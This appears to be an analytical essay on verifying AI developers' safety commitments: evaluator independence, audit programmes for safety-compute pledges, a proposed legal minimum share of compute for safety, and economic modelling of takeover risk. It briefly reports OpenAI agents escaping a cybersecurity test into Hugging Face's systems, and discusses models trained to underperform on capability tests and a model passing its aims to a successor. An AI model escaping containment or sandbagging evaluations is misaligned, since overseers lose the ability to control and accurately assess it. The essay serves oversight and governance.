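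Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of compute and provides devices and desks. METR has in the past declined payment from developers for its evaluations while accepting free access to their models. METR can afford to decline fees because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A developer can't pressure an evaluator by withholding a fee it doesn't take, but can still end its access, which may be more damaging than losing a fee for an organisation that exists to study frontier models.

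Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring its Claude models to Accenture's corporate clients. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluations. ITPro reports that Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this sort of work. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it earns more if its clients trust Claude. Other parts of the firm could lose some contracts if Faculty wrote a damning report.

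Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include real independence, which Clubic describes as having no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture seems unlikely to meet a strict version of that test, though defenders could point out that big accounting firms also audit companies in industries where they sell advice, and that a firm with Accenture's staff could examine several developers at once, as its agreement with Anthropic allows. Anthropic would lose little by choosing a firm with no stake in Claude to check how many chips the safety team received, because that work requires competence with records far more than familiarity with corporate uses of AI.

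Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor. It studies the inner workings of AI models and will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but people outside OpenAI should not treat it as an independent opinion, since its main readers are the researchers whose models it examines.

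Who selects the evaluators can matter more than who pays them. Reuters notes that some experts doubt the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. OpenAI can also screen the individual Transluce employees who come into its offices, for reasons of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These reasons are sensible, but a company could use the same power to keep out a critic. It would help if Transluce, which publishes refusals concerning documents, also published refusals to admit its employees.

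### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to thezvi, OpenAI later fired three of its safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the incident. The ostensible reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration.

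thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. A company has to be able to act against an employee who gives away secrets, even to a well-meaning outsider, and evaluators would get much less access if it could not. But all three former employees have criticised the November agreements as a structure that makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access in public.

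Whatever the truth about the three cases, they are likely to make other employees cautious. Evidence about a compute reserve often comes first from a researcher who asked for chips and didn't get them. If that researcher has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders, the safe course is to say that everything is fine. A developer could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing on topics that any employee may discuss with an evaluator, including how compute is allocated, and by promising not to punish anyone for discussing them.

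### Did OpenAI keep its September promise?

Critics say that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the agreements' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports her objection that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee.

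Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI has dictated different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's announcement supports some of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

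The critics are right that the access falls short of the promise. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The absence of standards doesn't explain the shortfall, because Anthropic had given METR something close to employee access a month earlier without any standard to follow. OpenAI's better defence is that the terms have improved. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the GPT-5.6 Sol model. Transluce now has editorial control, and Apollo can publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes.

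### An audit programme for a compute pledge

The programme below assumes that a developer has pledged to devote at least 10 percent of its research compute to safety research in every quarter of 2027. Compute is measured by the arithmetic operations that the assigned chips can perform. Monitoring the company's products does not count as safety research. The auditor would request six kinds of record.

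| Record | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| The pledge, the definition of safety research, and every later change to either | A definition that grew during the quarter |
| An inventory of all chips the developer owns or rents, with their types and dates of arrival | A data centre missing from the total, or a reserve made of old chips |
| The original logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips | Underpayment, late delivery and borrowing back |
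| The written purpose, code and results of jobs that the auditor picks | Product work under a safety label |
| Every request for compute from a safety team, with the answer and the name of the person who gave it | Refusals that a quarterly total would hide |
| Papers about compute that went to the board or its committees | Overseers who saw different figures from the auditor |

The auditor should copy the logs directly from the system that produces them, because a summary could leave out a data centre. How many jobs to sample and how to reconcile the logs with other evidence of chip use are separate technical questions.

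The volume of records is manageable because job logs are mostly numbers, which ordinary software can add up. People would need to read only the sample of jobs whose purpose is in question. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, were trying to reconstruct what many AI agents had done and why. They had six days on site, and Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

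Interviews would help the auditor decide which records to examine. The auditor should choose people from a full staff list and meet them without a manager present. They should include the heads of the safety teams, several junior researchers, the engineers who run the scheduling software, whoever decides on requests for extra chips, and the leader of a product team that gained chips during the quarter. The auditor should also interview former employees. The auditor could ask safety researchers which experiments they dropped for lack of compute, because a dropped experiment usually leaves a dated record of the request and refusal. Under rules like Apollo's, the auditor could not publish a researcher's account alone, but could publish what the records established.

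If the records were complete, the auditor could sign an opinion such as "The company made at least 10 percent of its research compute available to safety research in the first quarter of 2027, under the definition dated 1 January 2027." But suppose that jobs that were plainly safety research used 9 percent of the compute, and jobs that mixed safety with capability used another 2 percent. Safety's share would then be anywhere from 9 to 11 percent. Unless the definition included a rule for counting mixed jobs, the auditor could honestly sign for at least 9 percent but not for 10.

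If the developer withheld the logs of one small cluster, the auditor could sign with an exception that named the cluster. If it withheld a large part of the logs, the auditor should decline to give an opinion and say why. An auditor could not use this evidence to certify that 10 percent was enough or that the research was good.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge needs a more limited report, because it has no agreed unit or schedule against which an auditor could judge whether OpenAI was on time. Accountants have a form of report for such cases, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out specified checks and state what they found without giving an opinion. An auditor could list how much compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, how much had gone to superintelligence alignment in each quarter since then, and what share that was under each reading of the pledge. This would give the five senators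 who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 the percentage they asked for.

The Safety and Security Committee should receive the complete, unredacted report, on the terms Transluce has already obtained for its own findings. The Committee would then know of any shortfall before the next release came up for review.

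## The proposal for a legal minimum share of compute for safety

A law could require developers to reserve compute for safety, whether or not they had promised to. The AI Futures Project proposed such a rule on 5 August 2026. About a week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to control how fast it advances. The AI Futures Project spent most of a week on its ideas and calls them tentative. The proposal is still useful because it offers a way to avoid deciding which experiments count as safety research, which even a well-placed evaluator would struggle to do.

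### What companies would have to do

Each frontier developer would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers, and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. The AI Futures Project offers these percentages as examples and assumes that the remaining 5 percent would go to capability research. Both minimums are shares of a company's current compute, so the safety reserve would grow as the company's compute grew, whereas OpenAI pledged a fixed amount, a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023.

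The table compares the proposal with an estimate of how Anthropic uses its compute and with the baseline in Gan's economic model. The Anthropic column is approximate because it draws on the company's share filing and its safety figure for one week in July.

| Use of compute | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Gan's baseline | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, including free users | At most 34% | 45% | At least 70% |
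| Safety research | About 4% | 5% | At least 25% |
| Capability research and internal use | At least 62% | 50% | At most 5% |

Anthropic would have to double the share of compute that goes to customers and cut the share for capability research by more than 90%. Safety research would get about six times as much compute as now, worth roughly $2.2 billion over that half-year.

Companies would not have to reach 25 percent at once. The AI Futures Project would introduce the safety minimum in steps:

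1. The government sets it at about 5 percent, low enough that nobody need worry if companies spend all of it on capability research.
2. Companies publish the results of every job they run on this compute. They also publish the code, apart from exceptions that the auditors approve in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Researchers who want to withhold something else can appeal to the auditors, who see the complete records of the work. The auditors may allow it, but they have to make sure that the company publishes any advance in capability.
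4. The government adjusts these rules until the compute produces safety progress without much capability progress, then raises the minimum to about 25 percent.

With a 5 percent minimum, Anthropic would need to raise the share of its compute reserved for safety by only about one percentage point, so the first stage would mainly test whether the publication rules work.

The AI Futures Project credits Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, with inspiring the safety minimum. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety. This is the only part of the proposal that would take the choice of experiments away from the company's executives. But nonprofits could use only a little of the compute that a 25 percent minimum would set aside. A quarter of Anthropic's compute for half a year would have cost more than 30 times the $71 million that METR,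 one such nonprofit, recently raised.

Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check the totals, though their methods raise technical questions. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. It does not specify the penalties, how to measure compute, or the period over which a company must reach its minimum.

### Publication instead of classification

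The auditors in this scheme only have to check whether the company has published the work, which is much easier than deciding whether an experiment is safety research.

If a company uses its safety compute to find a cheaper way to train models, it must publish the method, and its rivals get it for free even though the company paid for all the chips. The company would do better to run such experiments on the compute it can use privately. It therefore has an incentive to use the published share for work it doesn't mind giving away, which includes a great deal of safety research.

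Publication would also let more people check the work. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, argues that if companies published all their AI research, informed outsiders could spot a breach as it happened. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good at this, because they have the expertise and a motive to complain. The author contrasts this with how METR prepared its recent report on risks at the leading developers. METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of misaligned AI, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a handful of METR staff could discuss what the companies had disclosed.

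Planned Obsolescence concedes that publishing everything would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead over China, and it expects governments to settle for outside auditing. The AI Futures Project also favours publishing everything under an international agreement, but would limit publication to safety research if the rule applied only in the United States.

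### How a company could get round it

The publication argument works well for a company that is free to decide whether to use the compute, but a legal minimum requires the company to use it on something. Its private 5 percent would soon be full, and any further capability experiment would have to go in the published share or not happen. The company would then choose between publishing a training method and publishing a study of deception. It might well prefer the training method, since a discovery that helps every company equally still improves its own products.

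Some discoveries would help the company that publishes them more than anyone else. A technique for training on 200,000 chips is valuable only to companies that have that many. A finding that depends on one company's architecture may be useless to others, particularly if the company has permission to keep the architecture secret. The company's researchers would also learn from their failed attempts and have the results before outsiders did. A publication deadline of a few weeks would reduce this head start, but the AI Futures Project does not suggest one.

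Publishing a capability discovery speeds up the whole industry, even when rivals benefit equally, whereas the rule is meant to slow it down. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that a 25 percent safety share would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute for capability research. The group chose this capability spillover rate of one fifth for illustration. At that rate, spillover would double the effective amount of capability research under the rule.

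A company that cared nothing for safety could fill the share with harmless but useless work, such as running the same safety test on the same model a million times and publishing every result. Outsiders would notice and might embarrass the company, but an auditor who checked only for publication would have no reason to object. This would still mostly serve people whose main aim is to slow AI development, because those chips would not be training a stronger model, but it would give nothing to people who want safety research. The government could reduce the problem by letting outside researchers choose the projects for part of the share, say a fifth of it.

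Other safety work is worth much less once it is public. A test for dangerous abilities stops being informative if its questions end up in the next model's training data. Few people would want a company to publish its most successful attempts to get a model to help with a biological weapon. Auditors can let researchers withhold such material, but must then judge what the work is for and whether it contains a capability advance. Publication therefore spares auditors some of these hard judgements, but not all.

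The AI Futures Project worries most that companies will not want to use their current production code and best algorithms in experiments they must publish. Safety researchers may then study systems unlike the ones the company runs. Requiring companies to publish more makes the rule easier to enforce but may make the research less relevant. The group says it is unsure of the best arrangement.

### Auditors who estimate the spillover

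The AI Futures Project also describes another design, which it considers competitive with its own. The company would keep its safety research private. Auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by building any capability discoveries into its leading models. The government would adjust the minimum according to these estimated gains.

A project to understand a model's inner workings might use 3 percent of a company's compute and happen to reveal a flaw in its training method. If the auditors judged that fixing the flaw would help the company as much as another 1 percent of compute for capability research, the project's spillover would be one third.

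Researchers could then use production code, and they could keep dangerous material secret without an appeal. But the auditors would again have to classify experiments, and they would also have to forecast what a discovery will be worth. If a high estimate meant tighter rules, the company would have an interest in a low one, and its engineers would know far more than the auditors about how they planned to use the discovery.

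The designs could work together. A company could publish by default, and auditors could estimate spillover only for the work it withheld. The auditors would have fewer projects to assess and could compare their estimates with the published projects.

### How Gan models safety research

Neither design includes a reason for setting the minimum at 25 percent or specifies what the company should give up to provide it. Gan, an economist, addresses the second question in detail in a single-author working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. The model's figures for the risk of catastrophe are Gan's assumptions, and nobody has measured them.

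The model's 18 months begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, and the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment, the chance of it per month is approximately

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given ability for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.7 to it halves the danger from then on. A company that slows down spends more months exposed to h but eventually takes the same steps. S also has longer to grow before the most dangerous steps.

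The monthly growth of S is proportional to ½ + ½√(s/0.05), where s is the share of compute for safety. Gan assumes that half of what a company ordinarily learns about safety needs no reserved compute, because people also learn from studying models in use. The other half depends on reserved compute, with diminishing returns. Under this formula, raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent makes knowledge grow about a fifth faster, and raising it fivefold, to 25 percent, makes knowledge grow about 62 percent faster.

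A regulator in the model minimises the probability of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival take the lead.

### Customers or capability research

If a company takes the extra safety compute from customers, they get less service but every new model arrives on time. Taking it from capability research instead lets customers keep their present share, but they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need after the 18-month period.

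Gan finds that the better choice depends on whether customers could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute at that point. If they could, they lose a lot from delay, and the company should take the compute from them now. If they could use less, it should take some from capability research as well. If customers can use everything except the 5 percent for safety, taking the compute from them reduces the danger by about a third more for the same loss of services. If they can never use more than their original 45 percent, taking it from capability research has an advantage of about the same size.

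The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions. If capability research already takes more than 64 percent of a company's compute, each percentage point taken from it causes so little delay that it should contribute compute to safety however much customers could use. Gan applies this to Anthropic, which spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on things other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, and concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But removing free users and safety research from the 73 percent leaves about 62 percent, slightly below the cut-off. The 62 percent is a minimum, though it also includes internal use that may not be research. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be too low for the conclusion to hold.

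The result also depends on how quickly customers lose interest in extra compute, which Gan describes as a choice about valuation. If they lose interest faster than the baseline assumes, the threshold rises above 100 percent and capability research should always contribute compute. If they lose interest more slowly, the threshold can fall to 43 percent, and the compute should come from customers in both cases. Larger sacrifices favour taking compute from research, because customers who have already lost a lot miss each further chip more. The model shows which factors the choice depends on, but it doesn't determine what any actual company should do.

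Compared with Gan's baseline, the AI Futures Project's rule takes 45 percentage points of compute from capability research and gives 20 to safety and 25 to customers. In Gan's formula for the speed of research, cutting capability research to a 5 percent share would stretch the 18 months to about 33. The assumed spillover, equivalent to another 5 percent, would bring that down to about 28. The delay would be 15 months without spillover or 10 with it, and the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could tolerate about 12. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan keeps safety at 25 percent but gives capability research 7.7 percent, which makes the delay exactly a year.

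### Early or late

Early safety compute protects against more of the danger. In the model, customers also lose less when the company takes a tenth of its compute away from them early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then. One of Gan's simpler schedules gives safety about 26 percent of compute for the first 12 months and 5 percent for the last six. It lowers the assumed probability of catastrophe to 52 percent, compared with 58 percent for a constant share of almost 15 percent that causes customers the same loss.

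The AI Futures Project would do the reverse, starting at 5 percent and rising to 25. The two plans are compatible only if the government completes the trial stage before the 18 months begin. Group members' median forecasts for AI that fully automates software engineering range from 2027 to 2030, so a trial that began in 2028 might come too late.

The two also disagree about when slowing capability research does the most good. When Gan's regulator has reason to slow it, it usually does so near the start, so that more safety knowledge is available for every later model. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time near the end, when very capable AI systems could help with the safety research, and criticizes fixed shares for adding most of their time too early.

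This dispute depends largely on whether safety research gets more productive as AI improves. Gan's baseline case is that it doesn't. Gan also tests a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability compute into safety research. If productivity stays constant, the pause should start immediately. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge no longer applies to the final models, the best time to start is about nine months in. No one has measured either quantity, so a law that fixed a schedule for years ahead would be based on guesses.

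### Committing before the facts are known

A legislature has to choose a minimum share without knowing how safety research works. In Gan's 13 versions of the technology, this ignorance is harmful only where there is spillover, meaning that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. The AI Futures Project assumed the same rate.

The regulator in this exercise must pick shares that respect both limits in all 13 versions. Gan measures each choice by its regret, which is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than if the regulator had known the true version. The best choice is the one whose maximum regret across the versions is smallest. If customers can eventually use all the compute that capability research frees, the best choice gives safety a 14.5 percent share and has a maximum regret of 5.9 percentage points. Knowing whether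 spillover was present would cut that regret to zero, while knowing whether safety research was unusually weak would not reduce it.

Spillover matters this much because it makes the losses from reserving compute for safety smaller than they look. New models arrive sooner than they would without spillover, so customers lose less, and an informed regulator would respond by requiring more safety research. High spillover is therefore a reason for a larger safety share in Gan's model. The AI Futures Project wants to slow capability research and counts any capability gain as a drawback, so it would raise the share only after the resulting capability progress had proved small. A legislature would have to choose between these approaches before telling auditors what to do with a high estimate of spillover.

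The result supports the design in which auditors estimate spillover, since that estimate is the most valuable information in the model. But Gan assumes that the regulator gets a perfect estimate for free. Real auditors' estimates would be rough and cost money, so the benefit would be smaller.

None of these results is independent evidence for the AI Futures Project's proposal, because Gan takes the most important inputs from it. The 75 percent probability of catastrophe comes from an example in the proposal, as does the judgement that good regulation could reduce it to 40 percent, which Gan uses to set how productive safety research is. One group of forecasters gave a much lower probability, 25 percent, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the medians in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, a constant safety share lowers it to about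 16 percent and an early schedule lowers it to about 14 percent. The threshold for who should pay stays the same.

Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute, and that the company follows the rule and has no aims of its own.

### Waste and gaming

A 25 percent minimum could waste a lot of compute. Safety teams might not have enough good experiments or enough people to run them, and returns would diminish as the share grew. A low starting level would limit the waste, and a company with spare capacity could donate it. The strongest reply is that wasted compute does not speed up capability development, but this supports the minimum as a way to slow AI rather than as a way to advance safety research.

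In its report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests a way to avoid some of the waste. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, could sign contracts with AI companies that might include compute subsidies for alignment teams. The government would then buy only what the teams could use. But a subsidy costs public money, and a company short of chips might turn it down. The think tank also wants any early policy to have few downsides if the dangers of automated research turn out to be small. A 5 percent minimum for safety might meet that condition, but a rule that cuts capability research to 5 percent of compute clearly would not.

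Companies could game the customer minimum as well as the safety minimum. A developer might sell compute to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on anything they retain from serving customers. It also wants the government to test the abilities of companies' internal models and adjust the minimums if progress is too fast. A company could train its models to do badly on those tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably catch this. They could give a model extra training on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and use AI to search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

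### Competition from abroad

The Institute for Progress thinks the US government could probably enforce rules on its own companies today by threatening legal action, but warns that rules only for American companies may put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months. But it believes China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If China did get close, American companies could speed up again. A slower pace might even widen the lead if companies used the time to improve their security, because at present China could steal the most advanced models soon after American companies build them.

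This reply may be right, but it depends on how many extra months Chinese companies would supposedly need without new American work to copy. If they needed only four to eight months, both delays implied by Gan's formula would be too long. The publication requirement makes this problem worse, because Chinese companies could read the published code too.

The objection is much weaker against a safety minimum on its own. A company could take the compute for safety from customers' share, and in Gan's model every capability would then arrive on its original date. Companies short of chips would probably choose this, because they seem to value their research more highly. The 70 percent minimum for customers rules this option out and causes most of the delay. A government that feared losing to China could adopt the safety minimum without the customer minimum.

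### A limit on risk instead

The share of compute a company devotes to safety research is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A developer could use 25 percent of its compute for safety and still release a dangerous model. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and would ideally prefer a limit on assessed risk.

Under that system, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period will lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would combine their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit. The group's example limit, for a case with three frontier companies, is about 1 percent a month. The group admits this is enormously high and compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight-hour.

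A company could meet a risk limit through precautions that would not count toward a minimum share of compute, such as choosing a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model that had tried to pass its own aims on to its successor. It could also move faster when it had good evidence that doing so was safe.

The AI Futures Project sees serious drawbacks too. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked. It would be hard to prove that an estimate was biased, but easier to check whether a company had used 25 percent of its compute for published research. Gan adds that fixed shares determine how long development takes but leave the risk uncertain, whereas a limit on risk leaves the length of development uncertain. A government might be unable to promise both a strict limit and a short delay. In Gan's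 scenario, it could promise both only if it was sure that safety research was at least 57 percent as productive as the baseline assumes.

A more direct problem for protecting a reserve is that a company could meet a monthly risk limit by working slowly and watching its models closely, while putting nothing into research that might take three years to produce results. The AI Futures Project concedes that a risk limit may not encourage such work enough. A minimum share would at least set aside compute for it. The group wants the government and companies to try a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, and expects more direct benefit from that than from any other trial it proposes. The trial could start before assessors are able to quantify the risk, which METR did not attempt in its report on the leading developers.

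## Checking from outside how compute was used

Even a simple rule, such as a minimum share of compute for safety, needs somebody to verify compliance. An outside checker has to establish how much compute a company has, how much of it each job used, and what each job was for. The checker can largely establish the amounts from ordinary business records. The purpose of a job is harder to establish, and the most advanced technical methods offer little help because their inventors designed them to catch countries and companies that secretly train forbidden AI models.

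### How much compute exists

A developer that acquires 10,000 AI chips leaves records with the companies that sell or lease it the chips, rent it the building, and supply its electricity. A checker can compare the developer's inventory with these records, which the developer did not write. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon.

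The site's electricity bill gives a rough check on the inventory. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, 10,000 chips would use about 10.8 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month. If the bill shows 20 million, the site probably holds more equipment than the inventory lists. If it shows 6 million, many chips were idle or absent.

A developer that understates its total compute makes its safety share look bigger. A safety team with 500 of 10,000 chips has 5 percent, but if the company runs another 5,000 chips elsewhere, the team has 3.3 percent. The electricity bill for one site won't reveal chips at another. A check of the total fails if a partner or a foreign subsidiary holds capacity that never appears under the developer's name. An auditor can ask for a full list of suppliers, signed by a senior executive, and write to them directly, but has no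 easy way to find a supplier that the list omits.

### Cloud providers as witnesses

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which already keep detailed records to bill customers and fix faults. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws on interviews with six providers, describes what providers can see. The last column of the table applies this to a safety reserve.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer falsify it? | Use in checking a safety reserve |
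|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible | The total, the grade of the chips and the dates |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in performance | Whether the chips were busy, and probably whether they were training a large model |
| Activity inside each machine | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance | A closer estimate of the work done |
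| Code, data and settings | No | Not applicable | What a job was for |

A provider could therefore certify a developer's total without reading any of its code, but it would not normally know which of the developer's teams had used the chips. The developer could solve this at little expense by putting its safety reserve in a separate cloud account and having the provider send the overseer a copy of each bill. The bill would show the type of chip, the hours and the dates, but the developer could still run product work in that account.

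Cloud providers have a financial stake in what they report about their customers. SpaceX, for example, earns a great deal from renting capacity to Anthropic, so it has a strong reason not to annoy it. When a company trains its models in its own data centres, as SpaceX and Google do, there is no outside provider to ask.

### Reconciling the logs with the chips

An auditor can add up the chip-hours logged by a developer's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, and compare the total with the capacity the company had. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this comparison compute accounting.

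Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for a 30-day month (720 hours), which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours. If the logs account for 6.5 million, 0.7 million are missing. That is only about a tenth of the total, but it is about twice the 0.36 million that a safety team with a 5 percent share should receive. Some of the missing hours may be idle time, because chips break down or wait between jobs. Auditors can check this using repair records and power meters, since an idle machine draws much less power than a working one.

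Whether the gap matters depends on what the company promised. If it promised 5 percent of all its compute, and the auditor takes the total from invoices, 360,000 verified chip-hours of safety work are enough, whatever the unlogged compute was used for. But if the company calculates 5 percent of only the compute it logged, it has to provide just 325,000 chip-hours, 35,000 fewer for the safety team.

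A promise that covers only research compute is more exposed to gaps in the logs. Suppose the logs show 4 million chip-hours of research, including 240,000 for safety, for an apparent safety share of 6 percent. If the missing 0.7 million chip-hours all went to capability research, the true share is 5.1 percent.

The auditor should count compute by the chips' rated speed, as in the testable version of OpenAI's pledge, rather than by the arithmetic the chips actually performed. Baker and colleagues note that AI jobs may use anything from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of a chip's capacity, and that there is no simple way to work out the rate from outside measurements. Counting by rated speed avoids this problem. It is also fairer, because a safety team with inefficient code has still received its chips.

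Reconciliation fails if staff can run jobs outside the scheduler, edit the logs afterwards or enter one job under two headings. Meters that the company does not control can reveal unlogged work. Sending the auditor a daily copy of the logs makes later edits visible, and giving every job a unique number exposes double counting.

### Old chips and bad timing

A company can deliver the right number of chip-hours in a form that its safety team cannot use. In the example, it could give the team all 10,000 chips for the last 36 hours of the month, which would supply exactly 360,000 chip-hours. The researchers could not prepare a month's experiments to run in one weekend, but the monthly total would not reveal the problem.

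The auditor needs the team's compute hours for each week, the largest number of connected chips the team could use at once, and the number of times other teams interrupted its jobs. The scheduler's logs contain most of this.

To check the grade of the hardware, the auditor can compare the chips' serial numbers with invoices and run a speed test against a chip of a known type. If the reserved chips run at a third of the speed of the company's newest ones, 360,000 hours on them provide only as much compute as 120,000 hours on the newest chips.

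### Finding out what a job was

An auditor can find out what a job did by reading its code, examining its data and results, and asking the researcher to explain the experiment. The auditor can also rerun the job to see whether it gives similar results. Checking every job this way would take too long, so the auditor has to choose a random sample.

If 5 percent of the jobs labelled as safety work belong elsewhere, an auditor who checks 60 of them at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong label, because the chance that all 60 are labelled correctly is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. This is true whether the company ran 5,000 safety jobs or 100,000. If only 1 percent of the labels are wrong, an auditor who checks 60 jobs will find an error less than half the time, and needs to check about 300 to reach 95 percent again.

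Finding an error is much easier than measuring the error rate. If an auditor checks 60 jobs and finds 3 mislabelled, the best estimate of the error rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent. An auditor who needs a precise figure for the safety share must check several hundred jobs.

Jobs also vary widely in size. Suppose a safety team's account contains 1,000 jobs, and one of them is a training run for a product that used 30 percent of the chip-hours. A random sample of 60 jobs has only a 6 percent chance of including it. If the auditor instead picks 60 chip-hours at random and examines the job that used each one, the sample will almost certainly include the training run. Accountants use a similar method when they sample individual dollars rather than invoices.

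To check that a company has used at least a minimum share of its compute for safety research, an auditor needs to sample only the jobs that the company labels as safety research. If the company has labeled some safety work as capability research, it has understated its share, which harms nobody. Sampling only the safety jobs limits the auditor's work and avoids the need to inspect the code for the company's next product.

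Sampling fails if the company can predict which jobs the auditor will choose, or can alter the records after learning which were chosen. Sampling also cannot determine whether mixed work counts as safety research, because that depends on how safety research is defined.

### Chip logs and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, contains the most detailed technical proposal for proving what a training run consisted of. The proposal has four steps.

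1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the AI model in its memory. It then stores a hash of the copy, which is a short code that anyone can compute from the data but that would change if the data changed at all.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training: the data in the order in which the model saw them, the settings, and saved versions of the model along the way.
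3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts that produced those models.
4. On a separate set of computers that both sides trust, they repeat short stretches of the training and check that the results approximately match the saved versions.

A developer would find it hard to forge a transcript, because the numbers that make up a trained model follow almost entirely from the data and settings. But researchers have already forged transcripts that passed an earlier version of the re-running test, and Shavit leaves the search for a provably secure test to others. The scheme is also hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist until the model produces them. Shavit presents the scheme as an outline with a list of unsolved problems.

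The number of inspections needed to detect a training run depends heavily on its size. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. To catch one the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model that used about 1/400 as much computing, they would need to examine about 24,000 chips, nearly a quarter of the total. Most safety experiments are probably even smaller, so catching them would take more inspections still.

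An auditor of a safety reserve could use the transcripts without the chip inspections. The developer would save a transcript of each safety training run, and the auditor would repeat parts of a few runs. Much safety research involves no training, because it tests an existing model or studies its inner workings. For that work, the developer could instead save the model version, inputs and outputs. Many of these jobs are small enough for an auditor to repeat in full.

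### From forbidden training runs to promised research

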